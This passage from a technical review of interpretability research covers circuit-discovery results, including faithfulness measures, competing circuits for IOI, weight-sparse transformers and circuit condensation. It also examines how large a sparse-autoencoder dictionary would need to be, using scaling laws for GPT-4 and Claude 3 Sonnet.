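Even at the edge level, circuits that keep nearly the same share of their models' accuracy can differ in KL divergence. Bayat Makou and colleagues chose a threshold for each model, and the resulting circuit kept 96% of the full model's accuracy in Pythia-160M and 94% in Pythia-1.4B, but the divergences were 0.28 and 0.50. Across prompt types, average divergence ranged from 0.23 to 0.27 in Pythia-70M and from 0.51 to 0.65 in Pythia-1.4B.

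The two measures can disagree because accuracy depends only on which token the circuit ranks first. Suppose the full model gives the right token a probability of 90%. A circuit that gives it 55%, and spreads the rest over the other tokens in the same proportions as the model, has a divergence of about 0.29. If the circuit gives it only 42%, the divergence is about 0.51. Both circuits rank the right token first, so both count as correct, but the second is a worse copy of the model.

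One likely cause of the drift is that ACDC's threshold limits the harm from each deletion but not the total harm, and a larger model has far more edges to delete. At the same threshold, ACDC deleted about 900 edges from Pythia-70M, with a divergence of 0.24, and about 9,100 from Pythia-1B, with a divergence of 0.49. Two models are too few to show that the number of deletions caused the difference, but they show that the same threshold can produce quite different degrees of faithfulness.

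The rule for choosing thresholds also allowed the drift. It accepted any circuit with a divergence below 0.5, and the circuits chosen for the two largest models had divergences of 0.485 and 0.499.

If the larger models' circuits had to match the smaller ones' divergence, they would presumably need more edges, and growth would look steeper. The next threshold down gives Pythia-1.4B a circuit of 3,770 edges, up from 2,097. If that were enough to close the gap, which is only a guess, growth from Pythia-70M's 436 edges would be 8.6-fold and not 4.8-fold. (These are the circuits used for choosing thresholds, so the counts differ a little from the averages given earlier.)

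### Faithful on average

Almost all of these scores are averages over many sentences, and there is more than one way to average. Wang and colleagues got their 87% for the IOI circuit by dividing the circuit's average margin by the model's average margin. Miller and colleagues also calculated a percentage for each sentence and averaged those, which gave substantially higher scores.

The results differ because a sentence's percentage score becomes very large when the full model is nearly undecided. If the full model prefers the right name by 0.01 and the circuit prefers it by 1, the sentence scores 10,000%. Miller and colleagues found a few sentences with scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Even the scores for the middle half of the sentences could span 50 percentage points, so a circuit that matches the model on average may not match it on many individual sentences. How often a model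 is nearly undecided depends on how good it is at the task, so the distortion may well differ between small and large models.

Adding edges to a circuit doesn't always improve a sentence's low faithfulness score. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that scores varied widely even when each sentence had its own circuit of a fixed size. On a single sentence, faithfulness could rise and fall as the circuit grew. The paper attributes most of the poor scores to how the faithfulness measure interacts with the distribution of edge scores, not to missing important edges. A search that must reach a fixed faithfulness target will add edges anyway, and those edges will count towards the circuit's size.

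The more faithful of two circuits is not always the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran each search method with 30 random seeds per task and compared circuits of equal size found by the same method. In some comparisons, the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse in a check of its behaviour on held-out prompts, so selecting by faithfulness would have discarded a better circuit that the search had already found.

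### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when the scoring method is fixed, a model may contain many circuits that pass the same test, and the reported size then depends on which one the search finds.

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) gave an early sign of this by putting six published circuits through three statistical tests. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outscore each other on a random example. The independence test removes the circuit and checks whether the remaining model's performance is still related to the full model's. The minimality test adds a random, presumably useless path to the circuit and checks whether each of the circuit's own edges matters more than the edges of that path.

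Two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests, while the IOI and greater-than circuits in GPT-2 small failed all three. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the greater-than circuit's with little loss of faithfulness. A 20% cut would reduce the 1,041 edges in Conmy and colleagues' IOI circuit to roughly 830. Both GPT-2 circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges.

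Trimming a circuit in this way still assumes that there is one right circuit. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, tested that assumption by searching for an IOI circuit in GPT-2, then searching again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. They found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. With every other edge set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. The two shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appear in either circuit, which is close to what chance would give.

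Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative circuits are part of the model's normal operation, unlike the backup heads Wang and colleagues describe, which take over only after the main heads are disabled. But neither circuit compensated for the loss of the other. When the researchers removed either one from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, slightly worse than a coin toss, even though more than 1,060 of the other circuit's edges remained. The 96 shared edges may matter a great deal, or the rest of the model may interfere when it is left running.

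Chen and colleagues also found an IOI circuit with just three edges. None of the three was essential, since the search could find other good circuits after any one was removed. The counts for this single task in GPT-2 small and its retrained copies therefore run from 3 edges to Elimadi's 16,000, but the standards are very different. Chen and colleagues required only that the right name score higher than the wrong one, which would happen half the time by chance, while Elimadi's largest count is for recovering 95% of the margin between the two names.

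They attribute the alternative circuits to the number of possible subgraphs, which grows combinatorially with a model's depth and width. If that is right, larger models should have more alternatives. Consistent with this, repeated searches shared far fewer edges in Pythia-1.4B than in Pythia-70M. With more alternatives, the count depends more on how well the search finds small circuits.

It is less clear whether the alternatives all do the same thing. The Pythia copying circuits worked equally well on one another's prompts, so Bayat Makou and colleagues concluded that the search was picking among interchangeable versions of one computation. To check their methods, they trained small transformers to answer either by copying from the prompt or by recalling a memorised table. The copying and recall circuits did not transfer to each other, so the tests can detect a real difference.

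*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It varied the analytic choices, including the ablation rule, the measure, the size threshold and the random seed. The resulting circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size, with an instability score of 0.27 against 0.42. But they were almost uncorrelated in what they did, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015, where zero means agreement at the level of chance.

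The two findings may be compatible, because Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the prompts and kept the test the same, while the other researchers changed the test. The ablation rule partly defines the task, so circuits found under different rules are for somewhat different tasks. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

### When a fixed protocol is enough

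The usual defence is that comparing models doesn't require the smallest possible circuit, because the errors might cancel if every model goes through the same procedure. Elimadi accordingly claims only that the counts are for the smallest circuit one algorithm recovers at a stated target, not the smallest that exists.

The measured size is *c* × *s*, where *s* is the smallest possible size at the chosen standard and *c* is the factor by which the procedure overshoots it. This factor cancels out of comparisons between models only if it is the same for every model. If *c* is always 3, for example, every count is three times too large, but the ratios between models and the growth rate are correct. If *c* grows with the model, the measured growth combines the growth of *c* with the growth of the circuit.

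This defence works well for Elimadi's comparison, because the models share an architecture and starting point, the prompts are identical, and all four robust models that passed the checks differ from the standard model in the same direction at 90% and 95%. The defence is weaker for models of different sizes. The gap between EAP-IG and ACDC widened as the Pythia models grew, so *c* must change with scale for at least one of the methods, unless the looser standard applied to EAP-IG accounts for the whole difference. Researchers who used only one method would have no way to notice such a change.

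Keeping the procedure fixed can also be difficult in practice. In the copying experiment, Bayat Makou and colleagues had to fit each search into a GPU's memory, so they ran the ACDC search with 256 prompts for Pythia-70M but only 64 for Pythia-1.4B.

A fixed procedure also can't help if the models' curves of faithfulness against explanation size cross, because which model needs more edges then depends on the faithfulness target. Researchers can check for this by publishing the whole curve for each model. If the larger model needs more edges at every target, the direction of the trend doesn't depend on the target, although its slope still may.

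For copying in Pythia, the circuit grows with model size under every standard tried so far, but how fast it grows depends on the standard. From Pythia-70M to Pythia-1.4B, it grows about twofold if source-level accuracy is enough, 5.6-fold with ACDC at the edge level, and about 19-fold with EAP-IG. Fitting a power law to each pair of counts and extending it to a model with a thousand times as many edges gives a circuit about 3 times as large by the first standard, 18 times by the second and 140 times by the third.

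## Models trained to have smaller circuits

Nearly all the counts so far come from models trained only to predict text. Such training doesn't favor a circuit of ten heads over one of forty that does the same job. A circuit from an ordinary model may therefore be larger than the task requires, and a projection based on it would overstate how large an explanation has to be. Elimadi's robust models support this, since they needed far fewer edges to reach 95% faithfulness than a standard model of the same size.

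In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained a toy transformer to add two-digit numbers. It spread information about each token over all the other positions, which made its method very hard to understand. A second version, trained with a penalty on attention between tokens, also got the sums right but used only a few attention links.

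### Keeping one weight in a thousand

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, applied the same idea to all of a model's weights. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. The share of entries they kept started high and usually shrank over the first half of training. The sparsest models ended with about 1 in 1,000 weights remaining.

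In an ordinary (dense) model, each neuron reads every channel of the residual stream, meaning every number in that vector. In a weight-sparse model, each neuron can read only a few channels, so the model has to limit how many it uses for one concept.

The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations of a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because ".add" should follow the variable if it holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string.

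For each task, they trained a mask that keeps or deletes each node, with a penalty on the number kept. Deleted nodes are frozen at their average activation over the training text. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which means the right answer typically gets a probability of about 86%.

A node here is a single neuron, a single attention channel, or a place where a layer reads or writes one residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. Edges in the Pythia comparisons are much coarser and can involve thousands of weights, so the two kinds of edge count can't go on the same plot.

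The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks, than those of a dense model that predicts Python equally well. The ratio was about the same at every target loss, so the ranking of the two models doesn't depend on the target, whereas it did for Elimadi's models.

### Nine edges for a closing quotation mark

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another responds positively to a double mark and negatively to a single one. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The model predicts a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative.

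The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges in total. Nine are enough to explain how the model closes strings, and the other 32 are not used for that task. Explaining everything these four parts do would require covering all 41.

The gap is much wider for a second circuit, which determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues reduced it to 7 nodes and 4 edges, partly by removing redundant pieces by hand and rescaling others to compensate. Its six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified description have another 1,217.

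A successful prediction is better evidence for the bracket circuit than its size. The circuit measures nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the text so far, so a long list should dilute the signal and cause the model to misclassify a nested list as flat. The full, unpruned model made this error, and so did dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues worked through only three circuits in this way. They chose circuits that looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

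### Larger sparse models

When Gao and colleagues widened their models but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models predicted code better and had smaller circuits. Larger Pythia models generally had larger circuits. The results may differ because a wider sparse model spreads the same number of connections across more neurons, so each neuron has fewer.

Allowing a sparse model more nonzero weights at a fixed width improves its predictions but makes its circuits bigger. Training on more text also improves its predictions, and generally led to larger circuits. This is a problem for projections to frontier models, whose developers rely on both methods.

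Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still gives the same limit. Even GPT-2 small, a dense model, has more than 100 million weights.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Better training methods could reduce this, since many neurons currently end up doing nothing. But part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware, because AI chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuitry for that is about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose circuitry that can handle scattered nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues conclude that training an interpretable frontier model this way is infeasible, and hope instead to work up to models about as capable as GPT-3.

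Draye and colleagues were able to work with much larger models because they imposed a weaker requirement. They took two already trained models, GPT-2 and the 7-billion-weight OLMo-7B, and trained them further to use as few attention links between tokens as possible while predicting text almost as well as before. After this training, OLMo-7B used 0.44% of its links, and its loss had risen only from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits that accounted for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer had up to 4 times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer edges than in the original models.

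Those are best cases, and for each model Draye and colleagues reported results from whichever of two ablation rules gave the smaller circuits. The method reduces the number of routes that information can take between tokens, but it leaves the weights dense, and the MLPs are no easier to interpret.

### When pruning creates the circuit

Gao and colleagues prune the model to find a small set of nodes that performs the task correctly, without requiring that the nodes do it the way the full model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple English stories and found that this omission matters a great deal.

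The basic result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two of three tasks, and on the third only some of them did. But Drori then invented a nonsense version of a pronoun task, in which the model should continue with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this more than 95% of the time. That circuit is at least larger than the one for the real pronoun task, which had about 10 nodes. But there was no reason for the model to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

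Circuits for the real tasks had similar problems. In one, an attention head that normally attends to the name instead attended evenly to the whole sentence. The circuit worked only because the channels that pruning had kept were nearly inactive on all words except the name. Pruning also changed what some nodes responded to.

The most worrying test used sentences with two people, where the model has to choose "him" or "her" to match the first person's gender. Drori pruned on sentences where the two people had opposite genders. A circuit can get all of these right by using the second name and choosing the other gender, but it will then fail when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that got almost all same-gender sentences wrong.

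Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Most of these experiments replaced deleted nodes with zeros, because that usually gave smaller circuits than replacing them with their average values, as Gao and colleagues did. Drori suspects that using averages would have been more faithful, but it gave circuits of around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit has better support, because they used it to correctly predict mistakes in the unpruned model. The 16-fold figure has no such support. It is an average over 20 tasks, and nobody has examined most of those circuits by hand. A stricter pruning method might also enlarge the sparse and dense circuits by different factors, which would change the figure.

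### One weight at a time

Some evidence for weight-sparse models doesn't depend on pruning. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) tests whether it is possible to describe briefly when a single weight matters, across all kinds of text and not just in one task.

They set one weight to zero and found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote as many as 100 small Python functions, each meant to pick out those places. A function passed if restoring the weight only where the function applied undid at least 75% of the damage, restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%, and the function applied to no more than half the text. For one weight in Gao and colleagues' model, a function with the description "the current word is *import* or *from*" passed.

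Among weights whose removal noticeably hurt prediction, 20% to 30% passed on new text in the sparse models, compared with 0% to 3% in the dense ones. The dense models' figure comes from a small sample, because very few of their weights have that much effect on their own. A stricter test included nonzero weights regardless of their impact and used ten more samples of text. The pass rate was 15% for Gao and colleagues' model and 0.4% for Pythia-70M. The fairest comparison is between two of Drori's models that share an architecture and training text, where the pass rate was 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one.

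So sparse training seems to make the parts themselves easier to describe, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model have no reliable description of this kind. Some of them may have a simple role that the Python functions couldn't express, since the functions mostly checked one or two neighbouring tokens. Even a weight with a reliable description isn't fully explained, because the description covers when the weight matters but not what it computes.

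### From sparse models back to dense ones

Frontier models are dense, so these results help with them only if a sparse model's circuits resemble a dense model's. Gao and colleagues tried to make them similar with bridges, small trained layers that translate activations between a dense model and a sparse one. They put a bridge before every attention and MLP layer and trained the bridges together with the sparse model, so that a computation could start in one model, pass through a bridge, finish in the other, and still give roughly the dense model's predictions.

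They tested this on two tasks in four-layer models. In the first, they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type from "double" to "single" and carried the change across a bridge to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. The effect was weaker on the second task, which was to predict a colon or a new line.

The tests show that the dense model has something like the sparse model's quotation-mark signal and uses it, but not that it computes the signal in the same way, let alone with an equivalent of nine edges. Gao and colleagues picked the channels by hand and call the results preliminary. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, gives two ways around the inefficiency of sparse training: extracting sparse circuits from dense models and developing more efficient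 training methods. It adds that the approach isn't guaranteed to extend to more capable systems.

Without bridges, even models trained on the same task may not have matching circuits. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of a 416-million-weight transformer to predict the next step in simple logical proofs. The dense model's circuits shared few connections with those of a model in which 75% of the weights were zero, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. The most important attention heads seemed to match much better, but many had tied scores, and the match fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random.

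A newer method works on the dense model's own weights. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate a weight matrix *W* by a product *AB* of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between *A* and *B* reads from a few channels and writes to a few. Their circuits needed fewer edges than those of rival methods at equal fidelity to the original model, in models with up to 27 billion weights (Qwen3.5-27B). However, they replaced only one matrix in that largest model. They replaced every attention and MLP matrix only in GPT-2 small, where they had to retrain the nonzero entries.

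### Condensing one behaviour

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, also starts from existing dense models, but tries to shrink the circuit for one chosen behaviour. The model's own weights stay frozen, and all the training goes into an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The method repeats four steps:

1. **Rank** the remaining edges by importance, using EAP-IG.
2. **Prune** the lowest-ranked 30%, so that they carry activity from an altered prompt.
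3. **Heal** the damage by training the adapter until the pruned model's predictions match the original's.
4. **Accept** the cut if accuracy on the task stays within 0.05 of where it started and the model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on a separate set of texts rises by at most 5%. Otherwise, undo the cut and try a smaller one.

Senthil Kumar applied this to eight models and four behaviours: IOI, subject-verb agreement, induction, and filling in argument names in a Python function's documentation (docstrings). In 30 of the 32 combinations, the condensed circuit was smaller than the one EAP-IG found in the unaltered model at comparable accuracy. The average reduction was 8.1-fold, ranging from 2.7-fold for docstrings to about 18-fold for IOI and induction. Without the healing step, the same loop produced circuits that were 7.4 times larger on average, so nearly all of the reduction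 comes from changing the model rather than searching it better.

| Model | Edges in the model | IOI | Agreement | Induction | Docstring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,041 | 58 | 453 | 160 | 144 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3,537 | 12 | 125 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8,993 | 18 | 263 | 104 | 519 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10,745 | 4 | 180 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13,833 | 169 | 1,054 | 404 | 1,877 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13,833 | 94 | 205 | 228 | 475 |
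| Llama-3.2-3B | 20,329 | 10 | 314 | 91 | 697 |
| Qwen3-4B | 43,993 | 135 | 190 | 88 | 608 |

(GPT-2 small has only 2,041 edges here because this graph has one input for each attention layer, where Conmy and colleagues' graph has several for each head.)

Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many edges as GPT-2 small, but its condensed circuits are about the same size, with a median of 163 edges compared with 152. The share of edges retained falls from 7.5% in GPT-2 small to 0.37% in Qwen3-4B. Across all 32 combinations, though, the link between this share and model size is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18).

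Senthil Kumar's fit gives 0.10 for α, the exponent in the power law used for the Pythia circuits, with a 95% interval from −0.21 to 0.41. The interval includes both zero growth and the 0.31 found for copying in Pythia at a common threshold. The fit leaves out the two Gemma models because several of their circuits have only three or four edges. Fitting all the medians in the table gives α ≈ 0.5. For a model with a thousand times as many edges, α = 0.10 predicts a circuit twice as large, and α = 0.5 one about 32 times as large. Senthil Kumar declines to infer a scaling law from eight models, which seems right.

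The sizes are also not always minimums. On docstrings, accuracy was still perfect when the limit on perplexity stopped the pruning. For IOI in GPT-2 small, a different procedure that trained the mask and the adapter together found a 5-edge circuit, while the loop had stopped at 58 edges. The joint procedure found no acceptable circuit in 20 of the 32 combinations, however. For 19 circuits with at most 13 edges, Senthil Kumar could test every subset, and 11 had no smaller subset that worked.

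### Whether the small circuit explains the original

The subject model is one of the five things that determine an explanation's size, and condensation changes that model. The 58-edge IOI circuit belongs to a model closely related to GPT-2 small. It explains GPT-2 small itself only if both models do the task in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that condensed circuits reflect how the original models work. Typically, all of a condensed circuit's edges also appeared in the larger circuit that EAP-IG found in the original model, compared with 8% expected by chance. The condensed circuits chose the same answer as the original models on a median of 96.5% of test examples. They also helped predict the original models' mistakes, with a median score of 0.894 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Circuits of the same size from the original models scored 0.645, while larger ones with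 no size limit scored 0.981.

But two models can use the same edges and give the same answers while computing different things in between, and Senthil Kumar says that the overlap in edges can't rule this out. The edge counts also leave out the adapter, which for GPT-2 small has 2.36 million weights spread over every layer. The adapter can't do the task alone, since accuracy falls to chance when every edge is closed, but it may have changed what the remaining heads do.

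One experiment suggests that the altered model is simpler than the original. Senthil Kumar took the heads that steer the name movers in Wang and colleagues' account of IOI, replaced their signal with the signal from another sentence, and checked whether the answer changed as the account predicts. It did so 93% of the time in the condensed circuit but only 64.5% of the time in unmodified GPT-2 small, probably because the full model has other routes to the answer. The account thus fits the condensed circuit better than the model it was meant to describe. The condensed circuit leaves out 9 of the account's 26 heads, including three of the eight backups, and anyone checking what the original model can do would need to know about those too.

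A developer could avoid the problem by using the altered model in place of the original, so that the explanation applies to the model in use. Weight-sparse models require 100 to 1,000 times as much compute. Condensation takes far less compute, but it raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by a median of 9% and simplifies only the behaviour it targets. After Senthil Kumar condensed one of the four behaviours, the circuits for the other three were typically as large as before. The table's four columns therefore describe four different altered versions of each model, none of which has small circuits for all four behaviours.

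## How many features a dictionary must hold

A circuit, condensed or not, covers one behaviour. Listing everything a model represents requires a dictionary, and researchers have to know how many latents it should contain. Most of the evidence comes from scaling laws, which relate the size of an SAE to how accurately it reconstructs the model's activations. Extending one of these laws until the error vanishes would give a number of features, but that number would be much less meaningful than the regularity of the laws suggests.

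### What an SAE scaling law measures

To fit a scaling law, researchers train SAEs of several sizes on activations from the same place in a model, then measure how far the reconstructions are from the real activations. They usually divide the average squared error by the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation, so an error of 0.3 means the SAE leaves 30% of the variance unexplained. The error also depends on *k*, the number of latents that can be active at once, since a vector is easier to reconstruct from 100 latents than from 10.

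In the April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied such trends in a four-layer transformer. They used the SAE's training loss as a proxy for the quality of its features, but warned that this proxy is imperfect and may fail at sufficient scale.

Adding latents to a dictionary can lower its reconstruction error whether or not they correspond to anything new. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model at the time. A single "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary split into two in the next and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also contained latents with no counterpart in the smallest, such as a group about earthquakes.

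In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary, which could have a latent for every possible direction. It could rebuild any activation perfectly with just one active latent, but it would reveal nothing about the model.

The error can also be low when most features are missing. Suppose a model has a billion features that each appear once in a billion tokens. On average, one of them is active on each token. A dictionary that omitted all billion would lose that one feature per token, which might hardly affect the error if dozens of common features were active too.

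### The fit for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained SAEs on GPT-4 at a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. They fitted the error as

*L*(*n*, *k*) = exp(α + β_k ln *k* + β_n ln *n* + γ ln *k* ln *n*) + exp(ζ + η ln *k*)

where *n* is the number of latents. The constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. The first term is the reducible error, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. The second is a floor, which depends only on *k*.

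With 32 latents active, the formula becomes roughly *L* = 1.49 × *n*^−0.163 + 0.20. The table also gives results for *k* = 128.

| Latents | Reducible error, *k* = 32 | Total error, *k* = 32 | Reducible error, *k* = 128 | Total error, *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.22 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.054 | 0.23 |
| 1 billion | 0.051 | 0.25 | 0.022 | 0.20 |
| 24 trillion | 0.010 | 0.21 | 0.002 | 0.18 |

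At *k* = 32, going from 131,072 latents to 16.8 million cuts the reducible error from about 0.22 to 0.10. At that rate, each further halving would take about 71 times as many latents. Getting the reducible error down to 0.01 would take about 24 trillion latents, 1.4 million times as many as the larger dictionary has. The SAE would still leave about 21% of the variance unexplained, because the irreducible error stays near 0.20 at any dictionary size.

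### Why 24 trillion is not a forecast

Even the 0.10 for 16.8 million latents is a prediction. Gao and colleagues trained a dictionary of that size on 40 billion tokens, but they ran out of compute before it converged and left it out of the fit. The 24 trillion figure is more than a million times the size of that dictionary, which was the largest they trained, and the dictionaries they used in the fit were smaller.

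Small errors in the slope greatly change the estimate when it is extrapolated this far. Gao and colleagues give their constants to two significant figures, and because of rounding alone, the estimate could be anywhere from about 14 trillion to 42 trillion latents. If the slope beyond 16.8 million latents were 0.14 instead of 0.163, the estimate would be ten times as large.

The choice of *k* matters even more. With 128 latents active instead of 32, the reducible error reaches 0.01 at about 36 billion latents, roughly 650 times fewer than with 32 active. Both estimates are for GPT-4, and the fit does not show which *k* matches the number of features the model really has active at once.

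Such a dictionary may also be impossible to train. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge on GPT-4 grows roughly as *n*^0.65, where *n* is the number of latents. A dictionary with 24 trillion latents would need about 10,000 times as many tokens as the 16.8-million-latent run, or at least 400 trillion. Each latent would be active about 500 times during training, on average, compared with 76,000 times in the smaller dictionary. They note that the trend has to break at some point, because otherwise the training signal for each latent would shrink towards zero.

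The formula also fails in the limit, because it has an error floor of 0.20 while an infinitely large dictionary could have an error of zero. For this reason, Gao and colleagues didn't expect a floor, but they added one because it made the fit substantially better. They guess that activations contain a range of components, some with much less structure than others. When they trained SAEs on random noise, the error fell with an exponent of only 0.04, compared with about 0.26 for activations of the same dimension from GPT-2 small. Over the range anyone can test, a component whose error falls this slowly looks much like a floor.

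### Larger models and other layers

Gao and colleagues tested how dictionary size depends on the subject model by training SAEs on a series of models that shared GPT-4's architecture and training set-up but differed in size. With *k* fixed at 32, the larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. The exponent relating error to the number of latents was also worse for larger models, so the gap in latents needed between small and large models widens as the error target gets stricter.

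Comparing GPT-2 small with GPT-4 gives a rough idea of how much the exponent matters. Halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents at GPT-2 small's exponent of 0.26, and about 71 times as many at GPT-4's 0.163. However, the two models differ in much besides size, and Gao and colleagues used a slightly earlier layer in GPT-2 small than in GPT-4.

A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained dictionaries of about 32,000 latents, also with 32 active, on three Qwen3 models. The dictionary left 20.4% of the variance unexplained in the 1.7-billion-weight model and 25.7% in the 8-billion-weight model.

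Some of this may come from holding *k* constant at 32. If a larger model has more features active on each token, 32 active latents will leave out more of them, however large the dictionary is. A comparison that let *k* grow with the model might show a smaller effect of model size, but the researchers would have to decide how fast *k* should grow.

The GPT-4 law also comes from a single layer. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, fitted similar laws to 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The exponent was high in the first layers, dropped in the middle, and rose to a peak about five-sixths of the way through. At that depth it was within about 0.03 of GPT-4's value of 0.181 (at *k* = 50).

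Gao and colleagues chose that depth. If GPT-4 has the same profile as the Gemma models, its middle layers are harder to describe than the published law suggests, and a complete dictionary would have to cover them too. The evidence for the profile is fairly weak, since most Gemma layers had dictionaries of only two widths, and the wider dictionaries had different training budgets.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a similar slope for transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that predicts a layer's output from its input. The unexplained variance falls as *n*^−0.16, so doubling the dictionary lowers it by about 11%. That law covers only a fourfold range of sizes, from 8,192 to 32,768 latents.

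### Dead latents

A dictionary's nominal size can be much larger than the number of its latents that activate. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not activate over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that standard, 2% of the latents were dead in their smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary therefore had only about 12 million live latents out of 34 million.

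Dead latents seem to be mostly a training problem. When Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries on GPT-2 small without any measures to prevent them, up to 90% of the latents were dead. They reduced this by starting each latent with the same direction for reading and writing, and by adding a training objective that used the dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones missed. With both changes, only 7% of the latents in their 16.8-million-latent GPT-4 dictionary were dead. It had more live latents than Anthropic's dictionary of twice the size.

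However, the test for dead latents is unreliable for very rare features. A latent for something that appears once in a billion tokens has about a 1% chance of firing in a sample of 10 million, so it would almost certainly count as dead. Gao and colleagues also applied their extra objective to any latent that had been silent for 10 million tokens. They note that this sets a loose minimum frequency of one activation in 10 million tokens. A method that finds much rarer features would need a different rule.

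### Concepts without a latent

Templeton and colleagues looked for missing features by starting with concepts the model could clearly recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. The researchers gave it a prompt about each concept, took the five most active latents, used Claude to generate an explanation of what each one responded to, and asked a person to judge whether any explanation was specific to that concept. Even the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the boroughs.

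They then did the same for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Whether a concept had its own latent depended mostly on how often its name appeared in text like the SAE's training data. In a dictionary with *N* live latents, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent if its name appeared slightly less than once per *N* tokens. This held for all three dictionaries, and the threshold was similar for all four groups.

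This gives a more direct estimate of dictionary size than the error curve does. Capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens should take a dictionary with about a billion live latents, around 80 times as many as the largest dictionary had. That is a long extrapolation, but much shorter than the 1.4-million-fold one from the GPT-4 fit.

A dictionary may not need a separate latent for every concept. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York state" would together identify New York City. Such combinations would let a smaller dictionary express just as many concepts, but readers would need to know which combinations to look for.

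### The faintest stars

In the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Chris Olah suggested that the features found by then were only a small part of the total. By his count, the dictionary had 13 million features. It had latents for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, but Claude's knowledge also covered small coffee shops and street intersections there. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model might have at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary, or more than a billion.

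Olah compares dictionary learning to a telescope that has picked out the brightest stars. The remaining features would be a kind of dark matter. They may be the vast majority, but each would be so rare that researchers might never resolve them without a breakthrough. Some could be memorised passages that matter in only one context.

The coffee shop argument depends on the model having a separate feature for each shop. The model might instead combine features for the neighbourhood, the kind of business and the words in the name, which would let it store a billion facts with fewer than a billion features. Olah says only that the dark matter may exist, and nobody can confirm it with dictionaries too small to contain it.

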